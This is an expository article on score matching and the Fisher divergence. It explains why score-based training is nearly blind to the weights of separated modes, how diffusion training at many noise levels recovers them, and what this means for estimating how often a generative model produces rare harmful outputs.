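# Score matching, mode weights and the frequency of rare harmful behaviours

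## Modes, scores and three different frequencies

Score matching fits a probability model to data by comparing the slopes of the two, meaning how steeply and in which direction the logarithm of the probability density rises at each example. Most other fitting methods adjust the model until it gives high probability to the training examples. Aapo Hyvärinen, a computer scientist at the University of Helsinki, introduced score matching in 2005 for models whose probabilities take too much computation to calculate. It later became the basis of diffusion models, which many image generators use. Score matching has a known weakness when data fall into groups that lie far apart, because the slopes then carry almost no information about how large each group is. Diffusion models largely avoid this problem by learning the slopes at many levels of added noise.

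The weakness matters to anyone who has to estimate how often a model does something rare and harmful. Suppose a generative model, a neural network that produces new text or images resembling its training examples, is trained on data in which 1 example in 1,000 belongs to a distinct harmful kind, such as letters written to defraud the reader, and the rest are harmless. After training, the model might write such letters ten times too often (1 time in 100) or ten times too seldom (1 time in 10,000). Either error may or may not visibly raise the training loss, the number that training drives down, depending on which loss the developers used. The error could also spoil the estimate of an auditor who must report how often the model writes fraudulent letters, depending on what the auditor counts.

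### Densities, modes and scores

A probability density $p(x)$ is a non-negative function that integrates to 1 over all possible outputs. Its value at $x$ is the probability per unit volume there, and the probability that an output falls in a region $A$ is $\int_A p(x)\,dx$. The point $x$ usually has many coordinates. For example, a 256 by 256 pixel colour image has 196,608.

A mode, as the word is used here, is a region of high density that a stretch of low density separates from other such regions. (Many textbooks keep the word for the single highest point of a peak.) The mode weight is the share of total probability inside the region, $w_k=\int_{A_k}p(x)\,dx$. Other names for it are mixture weight and mixing proportion, after the usual way of writing a distribution with two groups, which Dennehy, Muthukumar and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion models recover accurate mixture weights despite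 score function insensitivity*, also adopt:

$$p(x)=(1-\gamma)\,p_0(x)+\gamma\,p_1(x).$$

In the example, $p_0$ is the distribution of harmless letters, $p_1$ is the distribution of fraudulent ones, and $\gamma$ is 0.001. As long as the two groups barely overlap, $\gamma$ and the weight of the harmful mode are practically equal. But harmful outputs may not form a separate mode. A dangerous answer can differ from a safe one by a single wrong figure, and then no region of very low probability separates them.

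The score is the gradient of the log-density with respect to the data point:

$$s(x)=\nabla_x\log p(x).$$

The score at each point is a vector pointing in the direction in which the density rises fastest. For a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, it equals $-(x-\mu)/\sigma^2$, which is zero at the peak and points towards the peak everywhere else. Statisticians usually use "score" for a gradient with respect to a model's parameters, whereas here the gradient is with respect to $x$. *Estimation of Non-Normalized Statistical Models by Score Matching* (Hyvärinen, 2005) acknowledges this difference. The score is also unrelated to a score on a benchmark.

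### Measuring the mismatch between data and model

Write $p$ for the density of the data and $q$ for that of the model. The Fisher divergence is half the average squared difference between their scores, with the average taken over the data:

$$F(p\,\|\,q)=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\,\|\nabla_x\log p(x)-\nabla_x\log q(x)\|^2.$$

The Fisher divergence measures how far the model's scores are from the data's scores at places where data occur. Hyvärinen's objective includes a factor of one half. *Interpretation and Generalization of Score Matching* (Lyu, 2009), which gave the divergence its name, omits this factor, as does the textbook *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025). The factor doesn't change which model fits best, but it matters when comparing figures across papers.

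A Fisher divergence of exactly zero means that the two distributions are the same. Liu, Mackey and Oates (2026) prove this in *Probabilistic Inference and Learning with Stein's Method*. If the scores agree everywhere, the ratio $p/q$ is constant, and the constant must be 1 because both densities integrate to 1. A value close to zero is much weaker evidence that the distributions match. Zhang and Barber (2022) point out in *Towards Healing the Blindness of Score Matching* that when two distributions share the same modes, the divergence shrinks towards zero as those modes move apart, whatever weights each distribution gives them.

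The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, averages the log-ratio of the densities themselves:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\!\left[\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right].$$

The KL divergence is the average amount, on a logarithmic scale, by which the model underestimates the probability of what occurs. Maximum-likelihood training, which picks the parameters that make the training data most probable, minimises this quantity, because the part that involves only $p$ does not depend on the model. The KL divergence is infinite if the model gives zero probability to a region where data occur, so minimising it pushes a model to cover every mode. But a model can cover a mode without giving it the right share. In the example of the letters, suppose the model reproduces both groups perfectly and gets only their sizes wrong. The KL divergence is then about 0.0067 (in natural logarithms)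 when fraud is ten times too common and about 0.0014 when it is ten times too rare.

Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event:

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q)=\sup_A|p(A)-q(A)|=\tfrac12\int|p(x)-q(x)|\,dx.$$

Total variation is the measure closest to an auditor's concern. It is the largest difference in probability between the model and the data over all events, including "the output is fraudulent", so the model's frequency of fraud can differ from the data's by at most that amount. In the same two cases, the total variation is 0.009 and 0.0009.

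### Why the normalising constant drops out

Maximum likelihood is the older and more familiar of the two training principles, and the reason for looking beyond it was computational. A network can easily assign a positive number $\tilde q_\theta(x)$ to every point, larger for likelier points, where $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters. To turn those numbers into a density, somebody has to divide by their total over all of space:

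$$q_\theta(x)=\frac{\tilde q_\theta(x)}{Z(\theta)},\qquad Z(\theta)=\int\tilde q_\theta(x)\,dx.$$

$Z(\theta)$ is the normalising constant. Maximum likelihood needs it because a model could otherwise increase the training objective without limit by raising $\tilde q_\theta$ everywhere. But Hyvärinen considered the integral practically impossible to compute numerically in almost any case with more than two dimensions. The usual alternatives at the time were Markov chain Monte Carlo, which simulates by random steps and is slow, and approximations that could be poor.

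The score avoids the integral altogether. Taking logarithms turns the division into a subtraction, and the gradient of a constant is zero:

$$\nabla_x\log q_\theta(x)=\nabla_x\log\tilde q_\theta(x)-\nabla_x\log Z(\theta)=\nabla_x\log\tilde q_\theta(x).$$

That still leaves the score of the data, which nobody knows; there are only samples. Hyvärinen's main result removes it by expanding the square in the Fisher divergence. One of the resulting terms involves only the data and does not affect the choice of $\theta$. Another is the average squared length of the model's own score, which is easy to compute. The troublesome one is the product of the two scores. But $p\,\nabla\log p$ is just $\nabla p$, and integration by parts moves the derivative from the unknown $p$ to the model, provided that $p$ times the model's score vanishes far from the data. What remains is

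$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\!\left[\Delta\log\tilde q_\theta(x)+\tfrac12\|\nabla_x\log\tilde q_\theta(x)\|^2\right]+\text{const},$$

where $\Delta$ is the sum of the second derivatives. A plain average over the training examples estimates it. The squared term is small when the examples lie where the model's density is level, and the second-derivative term is low when those level places are sharp peaks, not troughs.

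Minimising $J$ recovers the right parameters as the sample grows if the true distribution belongs to the model family, the densities are positive everywhere and the optimiser finds the global minimum. Hyvärinen tested this on a multivariate Gaussian, where the estimates coincide with those of maximum likelihood for any sample, and on a mixture of signals from four independent sources, with sample sizes from 500 to 16,000. In the second test the error fell towards zero but stayed slightly above that of maximum likelihood. Both distributions have a single peak, so neither experiment tested how the method handles separate modes. He then applied the method to the kind of model he had designed it for, one whose normalising constant is unknown, by fitting 200 filters to 8-by-8 patches of natural photographs.

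Two restrictions of the original method shaped later work. Second derivatives take a lot of computation when $x$ has many coordinates. The method also requires continuous variables, because a slope is defined using nearby points, and there is no point halfway between one word and the next in a dictionary. Lyu extended the method to discrete data, but the models that now write most machine-made text came from work on maximum likelihood.

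### How diffusion models and language models learn and generate

Diffusion models got rid of the second derivatives by adding noise. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) traces their development from Hyvärinen through Pascal Vincent, who connected score matching to removing noise, to the modern systems. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020) gives the standard recipe. Each training step takes an image $x_0$, picks a noise level $t$ at random from 1 to 1,000, draws Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ and forms the blend $x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$, where $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as $t$ rises. The network takes $x_t$ and $t$ as input and predicts $\epsilon$, and the loss is the squared error. The best possible prediction is $-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$ times the score of the noised data, so a network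 that learns to predict the noise also learns the score at every noise level. To generate an image, the procedure starts with pure noise at $t=1{,}000$ and steps down to $t=1$. At each step it subtracts a portion of the predicted noise and, except at the last, adds a little fresh noise.

A next-token language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and breaks the probability of a text into a product of conditional probabilities:

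$$q_\theta(x)=\prod_i q_\theta(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}).$$

At each position the network outputs one number for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. The vocabulary is finite, so this sum, the normalising constant, can be computed directly. Training raises the log-probability of the token that came next in the training text, which is maximum likelihood and therefore minimises the KL divergence. To generate text, the model draws one token, appends it to the text and repeats. Developers of chat models usually then train the network on example conversations and with reinforcement learning, which makes highly rated outputs more likely. Some text generators use diffusion, but most chat models are not trained by score matching at any stage, so the weakness of the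 Fisher divergence does not explain anything that goes wrong with their rare behaviours.

In both families, the outputs depend on both the trained network and the sampler, the full procedure that uses the network to generate text or images. For a diffusion model, the sampler includes the number of steps and the noise schedule. For a language model, it includes the temperature, a number that divides the network's raw outputs before softmax, so that a low setting concentrates probability on the most likely tokens. Dennehy and colleagues separate the error a diffusion model makes in learning the score from the error its sampling algorithm adds, for instance by taking too few steps. The training loss measures only the error in the score. The same network, with the same loss, can therefore produce a harmful group at different frequencies under two samplers.

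### Data rate, model rate and deployment rate

"How often does the model do this?" can thus refer to several different numbers. Let $H$ be the set of harmful outputs. The data rate is the frequency of the behaviour in the training data, $P_{x\sim\text{data}}(x\in H)$. The model rate is its frequency in what a given model produces, with a given sampler $S$, on prompts from a given distribution $D$:

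$$r(D,S)=\mathbb{E}_{c\sim D}\big[P_S(x\in H\mid c)\big],$$

with $c$ for the prompt. The deployment rate is the model rate for the prompts and the sampler of actual use.

Suppose that 1,000 of a model's million training documents are fraudulent letters. At the auditor's temperature, the trained model writes a fraudulent letter in response to 1 in 10,000 ordinary prompts and 1 in 100 suspicious ones. Half of the auditor's test prompts are ordinary and half are suspicious. Only 2% of real users' prompts are suspicious, and the company runs the model at a lower temperature, which in this example halves both frequencies.

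| Rate | Calculation | Harmful outputs per million |
|---|---|---|
| Data rate | 1,000 / 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Model rate in the audit | 0.5 × 0.0001 + 0.5 × 0.01 | 5,050 |
| Deployment rate | 0.98 × 0.00005 + 0.02 × 0.005 | 149 |

The audit figure is about 34 times the deployment rate. The mix of prompts accounts for a factor of 17 and the temperature for the remaining factor of 2. This gap can arise even if the model learned every mode weight correctly.

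If training had made the fraudulent group ten times too large, an auditor who counted the model's outputs would measure the inflated rate. Someone who took the rate from the training data, assuming that a low loss meant the model had reproduced it, would get an estimate that was too low by a factor of ten.

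## Why the Fisher divergence barely registers mode weights

A low training loss shows that a model has reproduced a property of the data only if getting that property wrong would have raised the loss. With score matching on clean data, a wrong mode weight barely raises the loss. Wenliang and Kanagawa (2020), in *Blindness of score-based methods to isolated components and mixing proportions*, explain why using a simple example of two bell curves on a line.

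### Two peaks of the wrong size

Let $g_1$ and $g_2$ be Gaussian densities with means $-\mu$ and $\mu$ and the same variance $\sigma^2$. The data follow the mixture $p=w_p\,g_1+(1-w_p)\,g_2$. The model $q=w_q\,g_1+(1-w_q)\,g_2$ has the same two components, so its only error is in the weights.

The score of $p$ is its derivative divided by $p$ itself. The derivative of each component is the component times its own score, so

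$$s_p(x)=\frac{w_p\,g_1 s_1+(1-w_p)\,g_2 s_2}{p}=\ell_p(x)\,s_1(x)+\big(1-\ell_p(x)\big)\,s_2(x),\qquad \ell_p(x)=\frac{w_p\,g_1(x)}{p(x)}.$$

Here $\ell_p(x)$ is the posterior probability of the left component, meaning the probability that a data point found at $x$ came from the left peak. The mixture's score is therefore an average of the two components' scores, $s_1=-(x+\mu)/\sigma^2$ and $s_2=-(x-\mu)/\sigma^2$, and the mode weight enters only through $\ell_p$. Subtracting the same expression for the model gives

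$$s_p(x)-s_q(x)=\frac{2\mu}{\sigma^2}\,\big(\ell_q(x)-\ell_p(x)\big),\qquad \ell_p(x)=\frac{1}{1+\frac{1-w_p}{w_p}\,e^{2\mu x/\sigma^2}}.$$

The exponential grows so fast that $\ell_p$ drops from nearly 1 to nearly 0 inside a narrow strip, a few multiples of $\sigma^2/2\mu$ wide. Changing the weight only shifts this strip slightly. Outside it the two posteriors agree, because a point close to the right peak almost certainly came from that peak, whether the peak holds 80% of the probability or 20%. The strip lies near the midpoint between the peaks, where almost no data fall, so it contributes little to the Fisher divergence, which is an average over the data.

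Zhang and Barber illustrate this with $\mu=5$, $\sigma=1$, and a left weight of 0.2 in the data against 0.8 in the model. The formulas above give these values:

| Position $x$ | $\ell_p$ (data) | $\ell_q$ (model) | Difference in score | Density of the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (midpoint) | 0.2 | 0.8 | 6.0 | 0.0000015 |
| 0.5 | 0.0017 | 0.026 | 0.25 | 0.000013 |
| 1 | 0.00001 | 0.00018 | 0.0017 | 0.00011 |
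| 5 (right peak) | 5 × 10⁻²³ | 8 × 10⁻²² | 7 × 10⁻²¹ | 0.32 |

The scores disagree strongly at the midpoint, but only about 1 data point in 300,000 falls within half a unit of it. Numerical integration gives a Fisher divergence of 1.04 × 10⁻⁵, while the KL divergence is 0.83 nats (units of the natural logarithm) and the total variation is 0.6. A model with the right weights but with both peaks shifted by a negligible 0.0046 standard deviations in the same direction would have the same Fisher divergence.

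The letters from the earlier example fare no better. If the right peak stands for the fraudulent letters, with a data rate of 1 in 1,000, and the peaks are still at $\pm5$, the three measures come out as follows:

| Weight in the data | Weight in the model | Total variation | KL divergence | Fisher divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.83 | 1.04 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.009 | 0.0067 | 4.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
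| 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.0009 | 0.0014 | 3.8 × 10⁻⁷ |

Moving the peaks further apart makes matters worse very quickly. The Fisher divergence shrinks roughly in proportion to $(\mu/\sigma^3)\,e^{-\mu^2/2\sigma^2}$, so going from $\pm5$ to $\pm6$ divides it by about 200, while the KL divergence stays where it was. (Wenliang and Kanagawa state their limit in terms of $\mu/\sigma^2$. For a fixed $\sigma$ this comes to the same thing, but the exponent depends on the separation in standard deviations, $\mu/\sigma$.)

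The score still depends on the weights. The integral of $s_p-s_q$ along the whole line is the difference between the two mixtures' log-odds, here $2\ln 4\approx2.77$, however far apart the peaks are. Someone who knew the data's score exactly at every point could therefore recover the weights by integrating it across the gap between the peaks. But a trained network has to learn the score from examples, and very few examples fall in the gap.

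Nothing in the argument depends on Gaussians or on there being two of them. For any number of components with densities $g_k$,

$$s_p(x)=\sum_k P(k\mid x)\,\nabla_x\log g_k(x),$$

and wherever one component has nearly all the posterior probability, the mixture's score is nearly that component's own score. The weights drop out at every point whose origin is obvious.

### A mode where there are no data

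In one figure, Wenliang and Kanagawa split the data evenly between two peaks and set the weight of the model's left peak to 0.4, then 0.1, then 0.001. The Fisher divergences were 1.2 × 10⁻⁹, 3.8 × 10⁻⁸ and 7.6 × 10⁻⁷. For peaks that do not overlap, the corresponding KL divergences are 0.02, 0.51 and 2.8.

They also found a second failure, in which all the data came from the left peak but the model had an additional peak on the right, far from any data. The Fisher divergence was 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ when the additional peak held half of the model's probability, and still only 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ when it held 99.9%. In the second case, 999 out of 1,000 outputs would be unlike anything in the training data, yet the loss would be nearly perfect. Maximum likelihood would penalise this model heavily, with a KL divergence of about 6.9, because putting probability on the right leaves less for the left. Stein discrepancies,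 a family of score-based tests of sample quality, can have both weaknesses too.

Leaving out a mode that the data contain raises the Fisher divergence far more than getting its weight wrong. Suppose a model of the letters has only the harmless peak at $-5$. One data point in 1,000 lies at the other peak, where the model's score is wrong by 10, so the Fisher divergence is about $\tfrac12\times0.001\times10^2=0.05$. That is 100,000 times the divergence from making the fraudulent group ten times too large. A low score-matching loss is therefore reasonable evidence that the model has learned to write fraudulent letters, if the data contain them, but very poor evidence about how often it writes them.

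Wenliang and Kanagawa point out that the problem may not matter for every use. Removing noise from an image, for instance, depends only on the slope near that image, whereas estimating a rate depends on the relative weights of the regions.

### Blind in theory and blind in practice

One of the two facts called "blindness" is that the Fisher divergence can be exactly zero for different distributions if their support, the region where the density is positive, consists of disconnected pieces. Zhang and Barber proved that only equal distributions have a divergence of zero when they have the same open, connected support and the difference between their scores has a finite mean square.

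If $p$ and $q$ have equal scores, the ratio $p/q$ is then constant within each piece, but the constant can differ between pieces. With two pieces, the requirement that the density integrate to 1 puts only one constraint on the two constants, so probability can move from one piece to the other without changing any score. Score matching therefore can't determine how much probability each piece has, however much training data there is.

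Gaussians are positive everywhere, so the two-peak example belongs to the first case. Enough data would in principle reveal the error, but in practice the signal may be too small to detect. With the peaks at $\pm10$, the weights 0.2 and 0.8 produce a Fisher divergence of around 10⁻²¹. The training loss is of order 1, and double-precision arithmetic rounds numbers of that size at about the sixteenth decimal place.

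### What the weak signal costs in training examples

Between these extremes, the useful question is how many examples score matching needs. Koehler, Heckett and Risteski (2022), in *Statistical Efficiency of Score Matching*, answered it with a quantity called the log-Sobolev constant. For a model $q$ it is the smallest number $C(q)$ such that

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\le 2\,C(q)\,F(p\,\|\,q)\quad\text{for every smooth density }p.$$

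If $C(q)$ is small, a small Fisher divergence guarantees a small KL divergence, and therefore roughly correct mode weights. For a single Gaussian with variance 1, the constant is at most one half, so the KL divergence never exceeds the Fisher divergence. For the two peaks at $\pm5$, the KL divergence was 80,000 times the Fisher divergence, so $C(q)$ is at least 40,000. The constant grows exponentially when a distribution has a bottleneck, which is a boundary with very little probability near it and a substantial part of the distribution on each side.

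Koehler and colleagues also showed that, after training on a finite sample, the expected KL divergence is at most four times the largest relevant log-Sobolev constant in the model family, multiplied by a measure of how easily the family can fit random noise. When the constant is in the tens of thousands, this upper bound is very weak. A weak upper bound does not prove that the method fails, so they also derived a lower bound on the error.

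For this they used a density proportional to $e^{-(x-a)^2(x+a)^2/8a^2}$, which looks much like two standard Gaussians at $-a$ and $a$. They then added a parameter to the model, the coefficient of a smoothed step at $x=0$. Raising it moves probability from the left peak to the right one and leaves the shape of each peak practically unchanged. In large samples, the score-matching estimate of some combination of the parameters has at least $c\,e^{a^2/8}$ times the variance of the maximum likelihood estimate, where $c$ is a fixed positive number. Both variances are inversely proportional to the sample size, so score matching needs at least $c\,e^{a^2/8}$ times as many examples for the same precision. Going from $a=5$ to $a=10$ multiplies this bound by about 12,000.

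Simple counting provides the information that score matching fails to use. In the example with weights of 0.2 and 0.8, counting how many of 1,000 data points lie to the left of zero would give an estimate of the weight with a standard error of 0.013. But even a million data points would include only three or four within half a unit of the midpoint.

In simulations with 100,000 samples and $a$ ranging from 1 to 7, Koehler and colleagues found that score matching became much less accurate than maximum likelihood as the modes moved apart. When they removed the step parameter, the two methods did about equally well. The distribution still had the same bottleneck, but the model could no longer change the modes' weights independently of their shapes. The failure therefore requires both well-separated modes and a model flexible enough to reweight them.

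Neural networks are flexible enough to reach a low loss with the wrong mode weights. Koehler and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of 2,048 units on a mixture of two Gaussians, using fresh samples for 300,000 steps, and then integrated the learned score to get a density. The network learned the distribution when the peaks were close together, but when they were far apart it learned the shape of each peak almost perfectly and got the relative weights wrong. Held-out examples, like training examples, rarely fall in the gap between the peaks, so the network's loss on new data was still close to the minimum and the usual held-out test would not have exposed the error.

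### Samplers that follow the score

The same difficulty arises again when someone uses a score to generate samples, even if the score is exactly right. The simplest method is Langevin sampling. Starting from some point $x_0$, it repeats

$$x_{k+1}=x_k+h\,s(x_k)+\sqrt{2h}\,\xi_k,$$

where $h$ is a small step size and $\xi_k$ is fresh Gaussian noise. Each step moves a little way uphill and adds a random kick. Run for long enough with very small steps, the procedure yields samples from the distribution whose score is $s$, with the correct mode weights. But to get the weights right, the runs have to cross between modes, and crossing a deep gap takes an unlikely series of kicks in the same direction.

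In *Towards a Theory of Non-Log-Concave Sampling*, Balasubramanian, Chewi and colleagues (2022) analysed this case with Gaussians of variance 1 at $-m$ and $m$. The target gives each peak half of the probability, while the sampler's current distribution gives the left peak three quarters and the right peak one quarter. Without the factor of one half, the Fisher divergence is at most $4m^2e^{-m^2/2}$, which goes to zero as the peaks separate, but the total variation approaches one quarter. If three quarters of the runs start at the left peak and the rest at the right, after a few steps they fill both peaks with the correct shapes, still in a ratio of three to one. The ratio stays close to three to one for a time that grows exponentially with the separation, a phenomenon probabilists call metastability.

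Balasubramanian and colleagues also proved that Langevin sampling, averaged over its running time, brings the Fisher divergence below any target $\varepsilon$ in a number of steps that grows only as $d^2/\varepsilon^2$, where $d$ is the number of coordinates. The theorem holds even for distributions with many modes, provided the score does not change too abruptly. But it does not guarantee correct mode weights, because the three-to-one distribution also satisfies it despite having the wrong weights.

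In *Complexity of Non-Log-Concave Sampling in Fisher Information*, Chewi and Wibisono (2026) interpret the Fisher divergence using an identity that also gives the speed of the correction. In the limit of very small steps, the KL divergence from the sampler's distribution to the target falls at a rate of exactly $2F$ per unit of time, where one unit is $1/h$ steps. If a sampler's runs are split 0.2 to 0.8 between peaks at $\pm5$ and the target is split 0.8 to 0.2, the KL divergence starts at 0.83 and falls by about 0.00002 per unit of time. At that rate, correcting the weights would take 40,000 units, or four million steps with $h=0.01$. By contrast, settling into the right shape within one peak takes about one unit.

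In many dimensions, Langevin sampling can miss modes. Cheng, Fu and Farnia (2024), in *On the Mode-Seeking Properties of Langevin Dynamics*, studied narrow modes surrounded by a broad, thin background component, again with the exact score. Away from the narrow modes, the background determines the slope, so the slope doesn't direct a run towards them. They proved that a run starting in the background is very unlikely to come near any narrow mode unless the number of steps grows exponentially with the number of coordinates. If the background holds only a small part of the total probability, as it may, the run misses nearly all of the distribution. In their simulations with Gaussian mixtures, Langevin sampling had not found every component after a million steps. Their alternative method splits each data point into small patches and samples them in order, each conditional on the earlier ones.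 It found all the components with the correct frequencies in roughly ten thousand steps.

Wenliang and Kanagawa explain why the weights are still wrong if one first flattens the distribution, by raising its density to a power below 1, and then sharpens it gradually. Flattening changes the weights. If two peaks of the same shape hold 0.2 and 0.8 of the probability, taking the square root of the density changes their shares to one third and two thirds. As the density sharpens again, samples stop crossing between the peaks while the shares are still changing, so the samples keep the proportions they had when the crossing stopped.

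Better sampling cannot correct a wrong score, because even a sampler that moved freely between modes would reproduce the mode weights implied by the learned score in the gap between them.

### What a small Fisher divergence does guarantee

A small Fisher divergence does show that the distribution is right within each mode. Parulekar, Rout and colleagues (2025) proved a local version of this in *Efficient Approximate Posterior Sampling with Annealed Langevin Monte Carlo*. They restrict both distributions to a small enough ball around a point drawn from the first. On average over such points, the KL divergence between the restricted distributions is at most a constant times the ball's radius times the Fisher divergence. A small ball contains no gap between modes, so two distributions whose log densities have similar slopes inside it must be similar there.

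Stronger results hold for whole modes, and Chewi and Wibisono review two for mixture targets. Work from 2023 on Gaussian mixtures showed that a small Fisher divergence implies the right distribution within every component that receives a non-trivial share of the sampler's probability. In 2026 Jonathan Niles-Weed extended this to any components that individually satisfy a suitable inequality, such as log-Sobolev. If the Fisher divergence from $\rho$ to the mixture $\sum_k w_k\pi_k$ is small, then $\rho$ is close in KL divergence to $\sum_k w_k'\pi_k$, which has the same components but some other weights $w_k'$. He gives an explicit formula for these weights.

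In training, the data come first and the model second, so this theorem means that the data distribution is approximately the model with its modes reweighted. Both of Wenliang and Kanagawa's failures fit that description. In the first, the modes have different weights in the data than in the model, and in the second, the model has a mode that the data lack, so that mode's new weight is zero.

Suppose that a model has a low Fisher divergence, its sampler works well within each mode, and fraudulent letters form one mode. An auditor can then be fairly confident in a claim about the letters themselves, such as the share of them that impersonate a bank. The auditor still needs other evidence to say how many of the model's outputs are fraudulent letters.

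### Counts and other discrete data

One might suspect that the trouble comes from using derivatives. Matsubara, Knoblauch and colleagues (2022), in *Generalised Bayesian Inference for Discrete Intractable Likelihood*, found the same weakness in data that have no derivatives. Their discrete Fisher divergence is meant for models of counts and similar data whose normalising constant is too expensive to compute. In place of the slope it uses the relative change in probability between neighbouring values, which for a single count $x$ is

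$$\frac{p(x)-p(x-1)}{p(x)}=1-\frac{p(x-1)}{p(x)}.$$

The normalising constant cancels in the ratio, as it does in the score. Unfortunately, the mode weight also almost cancels when nearly all the probability at $x$ and at $x-1$ comes from the same component, because that component's weight multiplies both the numerator and the denominator.

Matsubara and colleagues showed this with mixtures of two Poisson distributions, the standard model for counts of independent events. When the average counts were 5 and 15, the components overlapped and the divergence was lowest at the correct weight. When they were 5 and 60, the divergence was nearly the same for almost any weight. They conclude that their method remains valid for mixtures but may need a lot of data to estimate the weights.

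Koehler and colleagues drew a similar parallel for pseudolikelihood, an older method that fits the probability of each coordinate given all the others. If the data are strings of 100 binary digits, each nearly all zeros or nearly all ones, any digit is easy to predict from the other 99, and the prediction is the same whether the strings of mostly ones make up 80% of the data or 20%. These methods compare each data point only with its close neighbours, which lets them avoid the normalising constant but also means they learn very little about the relative size of distant groups.

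### Filling the gap

If the weights are hard to learn because no data fall between the modes, one can put some there. Zhang and Barber do this by mixing both distributions with a third density $m$ that covers the whole space:

$$\tilde p=\beta p+(1-\beta)m,\qquad \tilde q=\beta q+(1-\beta)m,\qquad \mathrm{MFD}(p\,\|\,q)=F(\tilde p\,\|\,\tilde q).$$

They call the result the mixture Fisher divergence and prove that it is zero only when $p=q$, even if the original supports are disconnected. For the peaks at $\pm5$, they chose $\beta=0.5$ and a Gaussian $m$ with mean 0 and standard deviation 3. Plenty of probability now lies on the inner flanks of the peaks, where $m$ and the original components overlap. The slope there depends on how large each peak is relative to $m$, whose size is known. With weights of 0.2 and 0.8, the mixture Fisher divergence is about 0.039, roughly 3,700 times the ordinary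 one.

Training with it takes an additional step. Computing the score of $\tilde q$ from a model of $q$ would require the normalising constant at every update, which is the very thing score matching was designed to avoid. Zhang and Barber therefore train a network to represent $\tilde p$ directly, using a blend of real data and samples from $m$. After training, they estimate the normalising constant once and subtract the share that belongs to $m$:

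$$q^*(x)=\frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\tilde q(x)-(1-\beta)\,m(x)\Big).$$

They tried the method on two distributions in the plane, a mixture of four Gaussians with weights from 0.1 to 0.4 and a set of three concentric rings. The KL divergence from the data to the model fell from 3.52 to 0.17 on the mixture and from 0.22 to 0.01 on the rings.

Those are large improvements, but in two dimensions the normalising constant is easy to compute by numerical integration. For images that is infeasible, and a single Gaussian is unlikely to connect thousands of separate modes in so large a space. The choice of $\beta$ is also a compromise, because the network mostly learns $m$ if there is too much of it, and the gap stays nearly empty if there is too little. Zhang and Barber offer no theory for making this choice. Rare modes are harder still, because a one per cent error in the network's estimate of $\tilde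 p$ can easily swamp a weight of 0.001 after the subtraction.

Gaussian noise can also fill the gap between modes, and it spreads each mode outwards without changing the mode's total probability. But Zhang and Barber found that if a single model is trained while the noise in the data is gradually reduced to zero, the Fisher divergence becomes insensitive to mode weights again as the noise disappears. Diffusion training keeps what the network learned at high noise levels because the network takes the noise level as an input.

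## How training at many noise levels recovers the weights

In *Generative Modeling by Estimating Gradients of the Data Distribution* (2019), Yang Song and Stefano Ermon proposed training one network at many noise levels. They wanted to address the shortage of training examples between modes and the failure of Langevin sampling to get the modes' proportions right. Their sampler runs Langevin steps at the noisiest level, then starts each less noisy level from the previous level's results. Dennehy and colleagues trace the inspiration to Radford Neal's annealed importance sampling, which reaches a difficult distribution through a chain of easier ones. Proofs that the method recovers mode weights came later.

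### Noise keeps the weights and closes the gap

Write $\alpha$ for the quantity called $\bar\alpha_t$ earlier, so that a noised data point is $\sqrt{\alpha}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\alpha}\,\epsilon$. Clean data have $\alpha=1$ and pure noise has $\alpha=0$. The noise treats every data point alike, whichever mode it came from. Noising a mixture therefore gives the same result as noising each component separately and mixing them in the original proportions:

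$$p_\alpha(x)=(1-\gamma)\,p_{0,\alpha}(x)+\gamma\,p_{1,\alpha}(x).$$

The weight $\gamma$ is the same at every noise level, but the components overlap more as the noise increases. Take the two peaks at $\pm5$ with variance 1, and suppose again that the left peak has weight 0.2 in the data but 0.8 in the model. Noising moves the peaks closer together, to $\pm5\sqrt\alpha$, but keeps their variance at $\alpha+(1-\alpha)=1$, so the earlier formulas still apply with $\mu=5\sqrt\alpha$.

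At $\alpha=0.04$ the peaks are at $\pm1$. The scores of data and model now differ by 1.2 at the midpoint, down from 6 on clean data, but the density there is about 160,000 times higher. The wrong weight therefore causes a moderate score error where data are plentiful.

Removing noise shows the same thing more simply. At this noise level, a point at 0 could have come from either peak. The best estimate of its clean value is the average of 4.8 and −4.8, weighted by how often each occurs in the training data, which gives $0.8\times4.8-0.2\times4.8=2.88$. A network with the mode weights reversed would output −2.88. Many training examples land near 0 at this level, so this mistake noticeably raises the squared error. Learning to remove noise at a middle level therefore includes learning what share of the examples each mode has.

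The sampler determines the weights at the same noise levels. Diffusion models have a deterministic sampler, the probability flow, which adds no fresh noise and, given exact scores, produces the same distribution at every level as the random sampler. In one dimension its paths cannot cross, so with the correct score, every path that starts below −0.84, in the lowest 20% of the initial noise, ends in the left peak. If the score reflected the reversed weights, the dividing line would be at +0.84. The paths divide between the two peaks while the peaks are separating. After that, the low-noise scores only have to shape each peak, which they do well even if they contain no information about the weights. Dennehy and colleagues mention two studies from 2023 and 2024 that describe this division as a phase transition.

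### The KL divergence as a sum over noise levels

A classical identity makes this precise. Let the noise arrive at a rate $\beta(t)$, so that $\alpha_t=\exp(-\int_0^t\beta(s)\,ds)$, and apply the same noise to the data distribution $p$ and the model distribution $q$. Each distribution then changes as if its probability were a fluid moving with velocity

$$v_p(x)=-\tfrac12\beta(t)\big(x+\nabla_x\log p_t(x)\big),$$

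and likewise for $q$. In the difference between the two velocities the term $x$ cancels, and only the difference in scores is left. Differentiating the KL divergence and integrating by parts gives

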